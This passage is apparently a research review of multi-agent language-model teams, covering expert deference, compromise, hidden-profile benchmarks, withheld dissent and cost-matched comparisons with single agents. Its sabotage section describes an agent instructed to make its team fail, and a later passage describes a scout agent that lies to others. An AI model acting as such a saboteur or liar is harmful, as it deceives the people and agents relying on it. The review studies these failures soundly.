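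The agents in Pappu and colleagues' study depart from this simple model in several ways. They don't give every member equal weight, for one thing. If they did, a team's accuracy should be close to the average of its members'. On Humanity's Last Exam, the members averaged 17.6% and the best scored 29%, yet the team reached 28%. Only on MATH-500 did the team end up about halfway between the average and the best. (A team can also gain because different members know different answers, so these scores don't measure the expert's weight exactly.)

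The team also makes its final decision by vote. In the numerical example, if the other three agents stick to 20, they outvote the expert and the team answers 20, which is worse than the average. Multiple-choice questions have no halfway answer. Rankings do, but two agents rarely produce the same ranking of 15 items, and if all four rankings differ, the tie-breaking rule picks one at random. The vote doesn't average answers, so any averaging has to happen during the discussion, as agents bring their answers closer together. The expert can also change its answer then, whereas in the example it always says 10.

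### Compromise in the transcripts

To see whether agents compromised, the researchers had Gemini 3.0 Pro label the turns in about 30 discussions per task, all with a named expert. The labels marked where non-experts deferred to the expert or proposed a middle position, and where experts refused to move or gave way. Two people checked 50 of the discussions and agreed with 94% of the labels.

In one discussion of the moon task, the team disagreed about where to rank a portable heating unit. The expert explained that it should stay low on the list because the crew was on the light side of the moon and the spacesuits control temperature. A teammate called these points valid but proposed moving the unit up to eighth place as a compromise. In a discussion of the sea task, the expert itself gave way and moved a transistor radio from fourth to sixth.

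The table shows how the frequency of each behaviour correlates with the team's shortfall. A positive number means that teams with more of the behaviour did worse relative to their expert.

| Behaviour | NASA Moon Survival | Lost at Sea | Student Body President |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-experts defer | −0.44 | −0.06 | −0.68 |
| Non-experts compromise | 0.55 | 0.18 | 0.69 |
| Expert refuses to move | −0.27 | 0.20 | −0.57 |
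| Expert gives way | 0.58 | 0.16 | 0.61 |

Compromise went with worse results on two tasks. At sea, none of the correlations was statistically significant.

A team that starts far from its expert's answer has more to compromise about and might end far from it anyway, so these correlations can't show that compromise caused the errors. The experiment in which researchers told agents to copy the expert is better evidence, because the error fell when they changed the agents' behaviour. Pappu and colleagues suspect that models compromise because their training rewards agreeableness, but they didn't compare them with models that lack this training.

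### Larger teams

The researchers repeated the three group tasks with teams of two, four and eight agents, always with one expert and four rounds of discussion. Larger teams fell further short of the expert. The correlation between team size and the shortfall was between 0.32 and 0.59 and was significant on every task, whether or not the team knew who its expert was.

Every agent they added was a non-expert, so the result doesn't show that large teams are worse in general. Wu, Li and Li (2025), in *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, found that teams of four did better than teams of three on logic puzzles, but the fourth member was the strongest model available.

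### A member told to sabotage the team

Compromise may also protect a team from sabotage. In another experiment, Pappu and colleagues gave one agent the worst possible ranking of the survival items and told it to make the team do worse. The other agents had no special information. This barely hurt the results, whatever the team's size. The researchers suggest that compromise weakens a saboteur's influence as it does an expert's.

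Averaging alone would not give that much protection. If three agents correctly say 10 and a saboteur says 50, the average is 20, double the right answer. The teams probably noticed that the saboteur had ranked the most useful gear last and rejected its ranking. A saboteur that made only a few plausible changes would be harder to spot. Each condition also had only three runs.

Still, the experiment shows the danger of always deferring to the expert, since the team then depends entirely on having identified the expert correctly. Suppose the right answer is 10, three ordinary members say 20, and the team defers to a fourth member it believes is the expert. The team gets the right answer if that member is a real expert who says 10, but it answers 50 if the member is a saboteur who says 50.

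| Rule | Error with a real expert | Error with a saboteur |
|---|---|---|
| Average all four | 7.5 | 17.5 |
| Defer to the supposed expert | 0 | 40 |

If q is the probability that the expert is real, deferring gives the smaller expected error when

40(1 − q) < 7.5q + 17.5(1 − q),

which means that q has to be above 75%. The threshold depends on the numbers chosen, but a more damaging saboteur always raises it.

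Language models are not good at judging whether such a label is deserved. In *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, Qu, Fu and Hu (2026) showed models the answers of six simulated peers and gave some of the peers titles such as "team leader" or "research director". The more peers on one side had titles, the more often models switched to that side's answer, whether it was right or wrong.

A safer rule would choose the expert by past accuracy on similar questions and treat its answer as a default, which other agents could overturn by pointing to a specific mistake. Several of the messages GEPA produced work roughly this way. They set a high bar for objections, which suits a real expert but would also make it harder to stop a saboteur labeled as the expert.

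### When weaker agents change stronger agents' answers

Weaker members can make a team's answers worse even when no one is sabotaging it. In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) formed groups of three agents from GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and the weaker Mistral-7B. The agents debated for two rounds, sharing their reasoning. Wynn and colleagues compared majority votes taken before and after the debate on 100 questions from each of three benchmarks, and repeated the experiment five times.

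| Group, % correct before → after debate | Commonsense questions | MMLU, academic subjects | Grade-school word problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 GPT | 75.6 → 74.8 | 81.4 → 82.2 | 94.0 → 94.4 |
| 2 GPT, 1 Llama | 74.8 → 74.0 | 82.6 → 81.0 | 93.6 → 94.6 |
| 2 GPT, 1 Mistral | 74.6 → 72.4 | 82.8 → 80.8 | 93.4 → 93.0 |
| 1 GPT, 2 Llama | 66.2 → 64.4 | 65.0 → 68.0 | 88.4 → 92.8 |
| 1 GPT, 2 Mistral | 62.4 → 59.4 | 65.8 → 58.8 | 90.2 → 87.8 |
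| 1 of each | 66.6 → 65.4 | 57.8 → 63.4 | 86.8 → 90.2 |
| 3 Llama | 63.0 → 58.6 | 61.6 → 57.8 | 87.6 → 84.2 |
| 2 Llama, 1 Mistral | 58.2 → 50.2 | 51.8 → 43.6 | 82.6 → 75.8 |
| 1 Llama, 2 Mistral | 53.4 → 46.8 | 40.0 → 28.0 | 61.0 → 64.8 |
| 3 Mistral | 44.4 → 39.4 | 33.6 → 24.4 | 43.6 → 46.4 |

Accuracy fell in 21 of the 30 comparisons, including all ten on commonsense questions. Many of the changes are within the margin of error, typically one to three points for each score. The Llama groups show the clearest sign of harm from a weaker member. Groups of three Llama agents lost between 3.4 and 4.4 points by debating. Replacing one of them with a Mistral agent roughly doubled the loss, to between 6.8 and 8.2 points.

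Much of the accuracy loss occurs before the debate begins. GPT-4o-mini alone scored 82.6% on MMLU. When it voted with two Mistral agents, the group scored 65.8% before the debate and 58.8% after it. The vote therefore accounts for 16.8 of the 23.8 points lost, and the debate for the other 7.

Stronger agents sometimes prevailed. A team of one GPT agent and two Llama agents improved from 88.4% to 92.8% on word problems, close to the 93.2% GPT scored alone. This may be because arithmetic is easier to check than a commonsense judgment, so a good argument is more likely to persuade the other agents.

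Wynn and colleagues also found that more agents switched from right answers to wrong ones than the reverse, and this continued in the second round. An agent was most likely to abandon a right answer when no other agent agreed with it. The study had no control run, so some of these changes might have happened anyway.

The researchers told agents that they would receive a payoff for a correct answer and should maximise it. This didn't significantly reduce how often agents switched from a right answer to a wrong one, and in many cases they did so more often.

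Qu and colleagues measured both directions in a more controlled experiment. Four small open-weight models answered a question, read answers from six simulated peers who gave no reasons, and answered again. In the baseline, three peers gave the right answer and the other three each gave a different wrong one.

| Change | Mixed peers | Unanimous peers |
|---|---|---|
| Right to wrong, when all peers are wrong | 15.6% | 62.9% |
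| Wrong to right, when all peers are right | 32.7% | 51.5% |

They conclude that models are easier to mislead than to correct. But the comparison exaggerates the difference, because the right answer already had the most support in the baseline, so switching to six wrong peers is a bigger change than switching to six right ones. The questions a model first got wrong are probably also harder. The effect of six wrong peers varied widely by model, with Qwen2.5-7B abandoning 95.5% of its right answers and Gemma-2-9B only 18.4%.

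Stronger models resist a wrong majority better. In the logic puzzles of Wu, Li and Li, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite corrected its answer in only 3.6% of cases when it started in a wrong majority, compared with 30.0% for GPT-5 mini and 34.4% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Debate still raised the teams' accuracy, from 17% to 69% on the easiest puzzles, where agents could check each claim against the others.

### How human teams use their experts

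Pappu and colleagues contrast their results with those of human teams, which they say reliably match their best member once the team knows who that is. They cite *The effects of member expertise on group decision-making and performance* (Bonner, Baumann and Dalal, 2002), among other studies. *Is Your Team Using Its Biggest Resource?* (Baumann and Bonner, 2013) also says that groups weigh information better and generally perform better when members know who is good at what. Pappu and colleagues say that when no one knows who the expert is, human teams usually beat only their average member, much like the teams of language models. They ran no human teams, so the contrast relies on separate studies with different participants and conditions.

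*Making better decisions in groups* describes an "equality bias", a tendency in small groups of people to give everyone's opinion the same weight regardless of expertise, perhaps to avoid conflict. *A new measure of group decision-making efficiency* recounts an experiment in which pairs of people judged which of two intervals contained an odd target. Pairs did better than their better member only if the weaker one was at least 40% as sensitive. When the gap was larger, they did worse than the better member alone. *Casting votes of antecedents play a key role in successful sequential decision-making* similarly reports that equal weights work best when members are similarly able, while following the expert works better when abilities differ widely.

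Research on human groups also stresses demonstrability, meaning how easily a member with the right answer can show the others that it is right. *Self-Organizing Agent Teams Learn to Reason Together* (Pappu, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to teams that learned from practice problems how to organise their discussions. In one strategy the teams learned, DeepSeek-V3 contributed unusual ideas, but only o3-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 checked its disputed reasoning.

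On five mathematics and physics benchmarks, these teams averaged 66.7%, while their best member averaged 48.8%. If the teams had only picked the right answer whenever a member found it alone, they would have averaged 59.0%, so the agents must have worked out some answers together. The teams reached their score by running up to ten learned strategies on each problem and then picking one answer, which takes far more computation than a single discussion.

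Another team averaged 72.8% on science and logic questions. Its best member scored 65.9%, and the team would have scored 79.6% if it had always chosen the best of its members' answers. At least one of its discussions reached the right answer on 87.9% of the questions, but the agent that made the final choice often failed to identify it. Across eight benchmarks, teams improved most on their best member where outside models could most reliably distinguish correct reasoning from incorrect. On one competition problem, two of the three agents agreed on a wrong answer, and the third persuaded them to adopt its own after the team checked the solution step by step.

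## When discussion is needed: scattered information and withheld dissent

Most of the experiments so far gave every agent the same facts, so an agent working alone lacked only the others' reasoning. In many teams, though, each agent has different facts. If one agent monitors a network's logs, another its hardware sensors and a third its software errors, the cause of a breakdown may be clear only to an agent that has all three reports, and without discussion none of them would.

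The problem is hardest when the facts that everyone has point to the wrong choice, and the best option becomes clear only when members combine the facts that each of them alone knows. Psychologists call this a hidden profile. *When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence?* (2026) recounts that, across 65 studies, groups talked much more about shared facts than about private ones and solved hidden profiles far less often than groups with complete information. According to *When Truth Is Distributed* (2026), the amount of private information that members share predicts the quality of a decision better than the amount of discussion does.

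### A vote that can't succeed

Suppose three agents have to choose between suppliers A and B, and the better supplier is the one with more points in its favour. All three know the same two points for A. Each also knows one point for B that the others don't.

| | Points for A | Points for B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each agent at the start | 2 | 1 | A |
| Each agent after one exchange of facts | 2 | 3 | B |

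All three agents first vote for A. Asking each agent a hundred times, or adding more agents with the same facts, only produces more votes for A. Reading one another's answers doesn't help either, because every answer is A. In the martingale model, where agents count answers and ignore reasons, they would become surer of the wrong choice. But if each agent states its one private fact, all three can see that B is better, and a second exchange would be redundant.

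The agents have to exchange facts, because even accurate estimates can leave out what matters. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026) gives the example of one agent that knows which connector a customer ordered and another that knows which one arrived. If there are two equally likely types, each agent correctly puts the chance of a match at 50%, whichever type it has seen. The agents can find out whether the connectors match by exchanging the types, but not by exchanging these estimates. In a test with 60 orders that were more detailed, combining the agents' probabilities gave 44 right answers, while passing the specifications to one model gave 60.

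Sometimes an agent can't tell which fact to send until another agent asks. Chu and Shen gave one agent an error code and another the manual, and allowed 64 tokens of messages. When the first agent sent the code and the second replied with the matching entry, the final answer was right in all 100 cases. When the second agent had to send as much of the manual as would fit, it was right in 74. (For short manuals, a more compact format removed the difference.)

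Discussion can help much less when no agent has private facts. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (Hao, Wu and colleagues, 2026), five GPT-4o agents voted on 4,900 academic questions. When they disagreed, they answered again after either reading one another's reasoning or reconsidering alone. The vote was right 77.35% of the time in both cases, but reading one another's reasoning used 57% more tokens.

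### HiddenBench

Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, built a benchmark of 65 hidden-profile tasks for groups of three or four agents. They wrote three, adapted five from experiments with people and had GPT-4.1 generate the rest. They kept a generated task only if GPT-4.1 agents chose correctly at least 80% of the time with all the facts and at most 20% of the time with only their own share.

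In one task, four village leaders must decide where to evacuate. They all know that West City, across a bridge, has well-stocked hotels, and that East Town, through a tunnel, has shelter and volunteers. They also know that North Hill has only a school without much privacy, and that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to it. Each leader has one more fact:

- The river is just below the bridge.
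- A dam upstream is about to release water.
- A supply truck was heading for the tunnel.
- A massive fire has blocked the supply truck.

The river and the dam together rule out the bridge, and the truck and the fire together rule out the tunnel, though none of the four facts is enough on its own. That leaves North Hill, which villagers can still reach by car.

Across 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Alibaba and Meta, single agents with all the facts were right 80.7% of the time on average, while agents with scattered facts were right 30.1% of the time after discussion. Before discussion, the agents with scattered facts scored between 8.2% and 21.7%, so talking helped most models but closed only part of the gap. The best groups, all Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 67.1%, still 31 points below the same model with all the facts.

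Longer discussions didn't solve the problem. On the three hand-written tasks, GPT-4.1 agents scored 10.8% after five rounds, 23.3% after fifteen and 13.3% after twenty, though with so few tasks the drop could be chance. Adding agents didn't help either. Discussion raised accuracy by 34.8 points in groups of three and by 0.6 in groups of seven, although the larger groups had different tasks and the decline was uneven.

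Changing what the agents said made a much bigger difference. The researchers tried several ways of running the discussion on 18 of the tasks:

| Discussion, % correct | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.7 | 17.3 |
| With an extra agent that summarises every round | 24.1 | 71.3 |
| Two rounds of sharing facts and doubts, then a decision | 80.0 | 72.7 |
| Every agent states all its facts in the first round | 92.6 | 98.2 |

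In the two-round version, each agent shares one or two relevant facts and gives a reason why the leading option may be wrong. The agents then summarise the best evidence and vote. The table probably exaggerates the improvement, because its scores for ordinary discussion are oddly low compared with the 55.0% that Gemini 2.5 Flash reached on the full benchmark. But the agents could clearly use the facts once they had them, and failed mainly by not bringing them up.

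The instructions may be part of the problem. They limited each message to one or two sentences and didn't mention that other agents might know different things. Telling GPT-4.1 agents that their information might differ raised their score on the hand-written tasks from 23.3% to 36.7%, and telling them to share everything raised it to 46.7%. Groups of four people, who discussed the same tasks for 15 minutes, improved from 12.5% to 38.5%.

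### Newer models have the same trouble

Babu, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Consilience*, ran HiddenBench on newer models. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 7.7% before discussion and 43.1% after the agents spoke in a fixed order. With all the facts and no discussion, it scored 95.4%.

The researchers then had software choose which agent spoke next and what to ask it for, such as a fact it hadn't yet shared. When the software followed a simple set of rules, DeepSeek-V4-Pro groups got every task right. Across the models, accuracy fell most when the researchers removed the step that calls on agents that have said little. Some of the improvement must come from the requests themselves, because an agent asked for an unshared fact can tell that such facts matter.

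Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a similar test of the company's Claude models. Groups of four agents chose between two options in decisions such as hiring, investing or buying property, with 400 runs per model. Groups of Mythos 5, the strongest model tested, picked the right option about 85% of the time. Groups of the other models did so only 17% to 36% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time. So a more capable model can do much better, but even Mythos 5 groups lost some of the information they held between them.

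### Four behaviours and a threshold

An agent with a decisive fact also has to stand by the answer it supports while everyone else says otherwise. Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Discussion Gains Less When Dissent Is Withheld*, built a mathematical model of whether a group can recover when most of its members start out wrong. Each agent has a private answer and a public one, and the others see only the public one. The model has four behaviours:

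1. An agent that disagrees with the majority it sees may withhold its dissent and state the majority's answer. It does this with probability c, the withholding rate.
2. An agent that has withheld its dissent may come to hold the majority's answer privately as well. The probability of this is a, the internalisation rate.
3. An agent that states its own answer may reconsider if others disagree. The probability is ρ multiplied by the share of visible answers that differ from its own.
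4. An agent that reconsiders ends up with the right answer with probability r, and otherwise with the wrong one.

The last two behaviours combine into the net correction rate,

γ = ρr − ρ(1 − r) = ρ(2r − 1),

which is positive if reconsidering leads to the right answer more than half the time.

Now suppose that almost every agent is wrong and a few are right. The right agents always face a wrong majority. With probability c, a right agent withholds its dissent, and with probability a it then loses its right answer. Withholding therefore costs the minority a share ca of its members each round. With probability 1 − c, the agent speaks up. It then wins over ρr wrong agents on average, but has a probability of ρ(1 − r) of being talked out of its own answer, for a net gain of (1 − c)γ. The minority grows if the gain is larger than the loss:

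(1 − c)γ > ca, which means c < c* = γ / (γ + a).

For example, if ρ is 0.5 and r is 0.8, then γ = 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. With an internalisation rate of 0.2, the threshold is

c* = 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.2) = 0.6.

If agents withhold their dissent half the time, the right answer spreads because the gain of 0.15 exceeds the loss of 0.10. At 70%, the gain falls to 0.09 and the loss rises to 0.14, so the right answer dies out. Internalisation matters just as much. If a rises to 0.6, the threshold falls to 0.33, so a team that withholds dissent half the time can no longer recover.

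Above the threshold, the outcome depends on how many agents were right at the start. A team still ends up right if a large enough majority started out right, but discussion can't lead it to the right answer if only a small minority did.

### Estimating the rates from logs

In every round, Mansuri and colleagues asked each agent for its public answer and, in a separate call, for a private answer that they promised to show no one. An agent has an opportunity to dissent whenever its last private answer differs from the majority of the public answers it sees. Suppose the logs contain 200 such opportunities:

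- If the agents publicly state the majority's answer in 80 of them, c is about 80/200 = 0.4.
- If the new private answer also matches the majority in 20 of those 80 cases, a is about 20/80 = 0.25.
- If private answers change from wrong to right at a rate of 0.35 and from right to wrong at a rate of 0.05, allowing for how much dissent the agents saw, γ is 0.3.

The threshold is then 0.3/0.55, or about 0.55, and this team is below it. The researchers used Bayesian statistics to estimate a range of plausible values for each rate.

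The study's count of withheld dissent includes agents that honestly change their minds because of new evidence, since they also state the majority's answer against their previous private one. In models that reason before answering, the private answer matched the majority's and the shared evidence supported it in most of the rounds counted as withholding.

### What happened in the experiments

In the main task, five agents spent three rounds discussing which of two candidates to hire. The better candidate was the one with more positive findings. A shared briefing gave three findings for the weaker candidate and one for the stronger. With their private notes added, most agents saw four findings for the weaker candidate and three for the stronger. Zero to three agents had better notes, which put the stronger candidate ahead by five to four. Each round, an agent could reveal one private finding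 with its public answer, but it couldn't argue in its own words.

The experiments covered nine models and three sets of instructions. One set told agents to be honest even if everyone disagreed, one added nothing, and one said that the team valued agreement and that contradicting it had serious downsides. Agents withheld more as the pressure to agree increased. The gain from discussion, meaning the accuracy of the final majority minus that of the first vote, shrank as a team's withholding rate rose relative to its threshold. The same pattern appeared on HiddenBench and on a set of medical diagnoses.

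To test whether withholding was a cause, the researchers overwrote the public answers of four models. Replacing them with the majority's answer almost eliminated the gain from discussion. When the agents' private answers were used instead, the gain increased only for GPT-4o-mini. The other three models' public answers already matched their private ones, so there was no hidden dissent to reveal.

Models that reason before answering withheld less, but they were quicker to adopt the majority's answer privately, which lowered their threshold. Six models all gained more from discussion when their reasoning was turned off or set to its lowest level. Reasoning models also tended to reveal findings that supported their own choice. GPT-4o-mini, a much weaker model, revealed the decisive evidence more often and gained more from discussion, although it used that evidence less well once it was shared.

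A team of weaker models can gain more and still end up less accurate, because the gain is measured from the team's first vote. The result also suggests that telling agents to speak up won't help much if they are already honest but too easily convinced.

### Does the model explain the conflicting studies?

Mansuri and colleagues argue that discussion helped in some earlier studies and failed in others because the teams were on different sides of their thresholds. That could be true, but they didn't estimate the rates for those earlier teams. Some of the disagreement also comes from how the studies were run, including replies cut off before the answer, software that misread answers, and comparisons with votes of different sizes.

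The model may be most useful for showing when dissent does harm. If reconsidering tends to make answers worse, γ is negative, and a team that starts out right keeps its answer only if its agents withhold enough of their dissent. With γ = −0.1 and a = 0.2, they have to withhold it more than a third of the time (0.1/0.3). This fits the Japanese law debates in *L-MAD*, where one agent voiced a bad objection and the other two abandoned a correct decision. Whether encouraging dissent helps or hurts a team should therefore depend on whether its members can tell good objections from bad ones.

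The threshold has weaker support than the general pattern. It describes where a very large group eventually ends up, while the experiments had four or five agents and three rounds. In the worked example with c at 0.5, a small correct minority would need around fifteen rounds to double. The estimate of γ is also uncertain, because agents change their minds for reasons other than dissent. When the researchers shuffled the dissent in the logs, they found that reconsideration rose in proportion to dissent in only a minority of settings. Hao and colleagues found that GPT-4o changed 37% of its answers to disputed questions when it reconsidered them alone.

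A more basic problem is that the model tracks only whether answers are right or wrong. In the model, an agent that says "North Hill" has the same effect as one that says "North Hill, because fire has blocked the truck in the tunnel". When Mansuri and colleagues simulated discussions using their estimated rates, the model predicted the results well for teams that started with a correct majority. It underestimated how often teams recovered from an incorrect one, and those recoveries happened when agents shared private facts. On MuSiQue, a set of questions that each require several documents, the estimated threshold was zero for every team, yet discussion still raised accuracy. Part of the reason is that wrong answers in free text differ from one another, so they rarely form a majority.

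The model therefore leaves out the main reason for discussion when information is scattered. It is more useful for explaining why an agent's dissent disappears than for predicting what happens once the agent shares its evidence.

### Repeated opinions and new evidence

An agent that repeats the majority's answer tells the group nothing new. Mentioning a supply truck in the middle of an evacuation can seem just as much a waste of time, but the truck turns out to decide the question. A bare "I disagree" falls somewhere in between, since it shows that another answer is possible but gives no reason to choose it. Hao and colleagues found that such dissent does little against a majority. An agent answered correctly 5.6% of the time when all four of its peers were wrong, and only 14.0% of the time when one of them was right.

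Repetition can also do harm by making a fact seem more important. In *Rare, Relevant, and Still Wrong*, Imel, Charradi and colleagues (2026) wrote 60 decisions with 12 facts each and varied which facts they gave to every agent and which to only one. A separate model then made each decision from notes that listed which agents had stated each fact. The model gave extra weight to facts stated by many agents, even though those facts were common only because the researchers had given them to everyone. Removing the agents' names from the notes raised accuracy in hidden profiles by 13 to 24 points.

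Rarity isn't a reliable sign of a fact's value either. When the notes had room for only some of the facts, keeping those the fewest agents had stated worked no better on average than keeping a random selection. Keeping the relevant facts worked better overall but failed in hidden profiles, because misleading facts are relevant too. For example, a supplier may have passed every safety inspection but taken nine days to answer urgent repair calls. Both facts are relevant, and notes that omit either one can lead to the wrong decision even if everything in them is true.

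A better test is whether a message contains a fact that isn't yet in the transcript and that would count for or against an option if true. Babu and colleagues' software scores repetition and new evidence separately for this reason. But a group that applies this test too early can still reject a decisive fact, because the supply truck has no bearing on the tunnel until someone mentions the fire. It seems safer to collect every agent's private facts first and decide what is peripheral afterwards.

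New evidence can also be false. In another of Anthropic's experiments, an agent chose routes using reports from four scouts, one of which sometimes lied. As the lies became more frequent, the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to about 62%, while Mythos 5's stayed near 85%. Anthropic points out that agents which trust a lone dissenter more readily will also be easier to deceive. That trade-off is less severe if the dissenter gives a fact that the others can check, because they can then judge the claim without deciding whether to trust the dissenter.

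## Teams and single agents compared at equal cost

Even a discussion that improves a decision may be a poor use of tokens. In the earlier example, five agents that debated a 100-token question for five rounds read and wrote 49,500 tokens in total. A single agent answers the same question with 400, so the debate used enough tokens for about 124 separate answers and a vote. Copies of one model share many of their mistakes, so the last hundred votes might add little. But the developer could instead spend the same budget on one long, careful answer or on a better model.

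Many comparisons of teams and single agents don't control for computation. In 2026, Dat Tran and Douwe Kiela compared the two on questions that take several steps of reasoning, with the same limit on computation for both. They told VentureBeat, for its article *Are you paying an AI ‘swarm tax’?*, that teams often get more computation through "extra calls, longer traces, or more coordination steps". If such a team does better, the extra computation may be the whole reason.

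### What has to be equal

Equal cost can mean equal tokens, equal money or an equal amount of reasoning, and the choice affects the comparison. If output tokens cost five times as much as input tokens, the debate above costs as much as 53 separate answers, because most of its tokens are input. Tran and Kiela equalised "thinking tokens", which count only intermediate reasoning, so the tokens a team uses to read its members' messages are not counted.

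The team and the single agent also need the same tools. If only the team can search the web, the test mostly measures the value of web search. It also helps if developers publish how many tokens their systems use. *Beyond Rule-Based Workflows* (2026) compares two team systems with the same roles and models, but first had to rebuild the older one because its developers had reported accuracy without token counts.

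The effect of answer format is easier to overlook. In one experiment in *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) limited every reply to 350 tokens and told agents to put their answer after their reasoning. Agents running on Ministral-3-8B, a small open-weight model, wrote much longer replies after reading their peers' replies, but not when revising alone. By the last round, 82% of debate replies had no readable answer, compared with 30% when agents revised alone. Debate scored 40.7% and revising alone scored 67.0%. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, the scores were 62.0% and 65.3%, so the gap shrank from 26 points to 3.

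### Six team designs against one agent

In *Do More Agents Help?*, Fu, Fang and colleagues (2026) built a test system called BenchAgent and used it to compare six published team designs with a single agent. In LLM-Debate, CAMEL, AutoGen and ChatEval, agents exchange answers or messages in set roles. Jarvis has a controller that plans the task and assigns its parts. EvoAgent keeps changing its agents' instructions to try to improve them.

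All seven systems used GPT-4.1 and had the same questions, available tools, answer format and scoring. The single agent could take up to 15 steps, plus 10 by a helper that searches the web. A team could start several such runs, each with the same limits, so the total number of tokens was free to vary. These are the averages over three runs of 3,302 questions from ten benchmarks:

| System | % correct | Difference from single agent | Tokens per question | Tokens relative to single agent |
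|---|---|---|---|---|
| EvoAgent | 79.70 | +3.05 | 30,037 | 1.27 |
| Single agent | 76.65 | | 23,713 | 1 |
| ChatEval | 74.94 | −1.71 | 103,023 | 4.34 |
| LLM-Debate | 74.69 | −1.96 | 32,987 | 1.39 |
| Jarvis | 69.32 | −7.33 | 8,654 | 0.36 |
| CAMEL | 68.59 | −8.06 | 7,725 | 0.33 |
| AutoGen | 67.89 | −8.76 | 11,635 | 0.49 |

Five of the six teams scored lower than the single agent in every run. However, the three lowest-scoring teams used less than half as many tokens as the single agent and might have done better with more. The evidence is strongest against ChatEval and LLM-Debate, which scored lower than the single agent despite using more tokens.

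The averages hide large differences between tasks. ChatEval followed detailed instructions correctly 85.3% of the time, compared with 63.1% for the single agent, though it used almost 14 times as many tokens. On hard competition mathematics, it scored 4.4%, while the single agent scored 48.9%. LLM-Debate was nearly ten points ahead of the single agent on one of the two programming benchmarks. EvoAgent's overall lead depends heavily on BBH, a set of reasoning puzzles. It answered about 101 more questions correctly than the single agent, and 65 of those were from BBH. Without BBH, its lead is 1.2 points.

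Single agents can waste tokens too. On HotpotQA, where questions require facts from more than one document, the single agent used 77,984 tokens per question and scored 63.1%, while Jarvis used 2,748 and scored 64.4%.

To find the source of ChatEval's losses, Fu and colleagues compared the first answer from its "Math Expert" with the team's final answer on 371 grade-school word problems from one run. The team had changed 36 right answers to wrong ones and corrected 6 wrong ones. In one example, the right answer was still in the agents' messages but missing from the final output. Some of the damage may therefore come from the step that combines the messages, which a developer could fix without changing the discussion.

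The ranking changed on GAIA, a set of 165 tasks in which agents have to search the web, open files and combine what they find. Fu and colleagues ran it once with GPT-4.1 and once with Qwen3-32B, a smaller open-weight model:

| System | GPT-4.1, % correct | Tokens per task | Qwen3-32B, % correct | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 37.6 | 460,000 | 30.9 | 269,000 |
| Jarvis | 46.7 | 332,000 | 26.1 | 214,000 |
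| CAMEL | 39.4 | 469,000 | 25.5 | 94,000 |
| ChatEval | 38.2 | 1,887,000 | 19.4 | 479,000 |
| LLM-Debate | 37.0 | 415,000 | 17.6 | 266,000 |
| EvoAgent | 36.4 | 1,574,000 | 24.2 | 926,000 |
| AutoGen | 35.8 | 383,000 | 18.8 | 310,000 |

With GPT-4.1, Jarvis solved 15 more tasks than the single agent and used fewer tokens. With Qwen3-32B, every team did worse than the single agent. A weaker model may write poorer plans and lose more information at each handover, but this is a guess, since there was only one run per model.

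A different kind of team did much better on the same tasks. Fu and colleagues ran GPT-4.1 inside Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which can create agents and assign their work while it runs. The instructions named a planner, a solver, a verifier and a writer. This team solved 66.7% of the tasks, using about 53,000 tokens per task.

The flexible organisation may not explain the team's score, because almost everything else differed too, including the tools, the time limits and the way tasks were grouped into batches. Nor does it obviously explain why the Claude Code team solved 60% of the easiest tasks and 69% of the hardest, when all seven systems in the main comparison did worse as the tasks got harder. BenchAgent's ordinary single agent solved 65% of the tasks when it ran on GLM-5, a stronger model, although it used far more tokens. A developer with a fixed budget should probably try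 a better model before designing a team.

### Ten agents revising alone

Bertalanič and Fortuna's main experiments compare debate with a method that uses the same agents but less compute. Ten copies of a small model answer a question, revise twice and then vote. In the debate, each agent reads the answers and shortened reasoning of the other nine before it revises. In one control, it reads reasoning about unrelated problems instead, and in the other it sees only its own previous answer. All three conditions use the same model, number of agents and number of revisions, so the comparison isolates what agents gain from reading one another's work.

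The questions were word problems with unusually large numbers (GSM-Hard) and multiple-choice questions in five technical subjects (MMLU-Hard). Each score is an average of three runs:

| Questions and model | One agent, one answer | Debate | Unrelated reasoning | Revising alone | Tokens, debate | Tokens, revising alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B | 25.6 | 58.8 | 63.2 | 61.0 | 18,240 | 5,396 |
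| GSM-Hard, Ministral-3-8B | 24.7 | 20.7 | 31.3 | 48.3 | 23,816 | 10,707 |
| GSM-Hard, Llama-3.1-8B | 19.7 | 39.3 | 40.3 | 41.0 | 17,809 | 5,335 |
| MMLU-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B | 57.3 | 60.7 | 65.0 | 66.7 | 17,401 | 6,170 |
| MMLU-Hard, Ministral-3-8B | 53.7 | 62.0 | 65.3 | 65.3 | 28,631 | 12,831 |
| MMLU-Hard, Llama-3.1-8B | 46.0 | 45.0 | 43.7 | 47.7 | 18,723 | 7,009 |

Revising alone scored higher than debate in all six rows and used less than half the tokens, though the two Llama differences could be due to chance. In the first row, debate more than doubled the score of a single answer, but agents that revised alone and agents that read about the wrong problem both improved more than agents that debated.

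Almost all the extra tokens in the debates were input. On GSM-Hard, the Qwen agents read 15,812 tokens when they debated and 3,060 when they revised alone, but wrote about the same amount in both cases. Debating used 3.4 times as many tokens as revising alone, but would cost 1.9 times as much if output tokens were five times the price of input tokens.

These results favour voting over discussion, but they don't show that one agent is enough, because "revising alone" still involves ten agents and a vote. Bertalanič and Fortuna tested one agent separately by asking it to work carefully, check its answer and produce up to ten times the usual output. On MMLU-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B scored 66.7% this way with 619 tokens per question, while the ten-agent debate scored 60.7% with 17,401.

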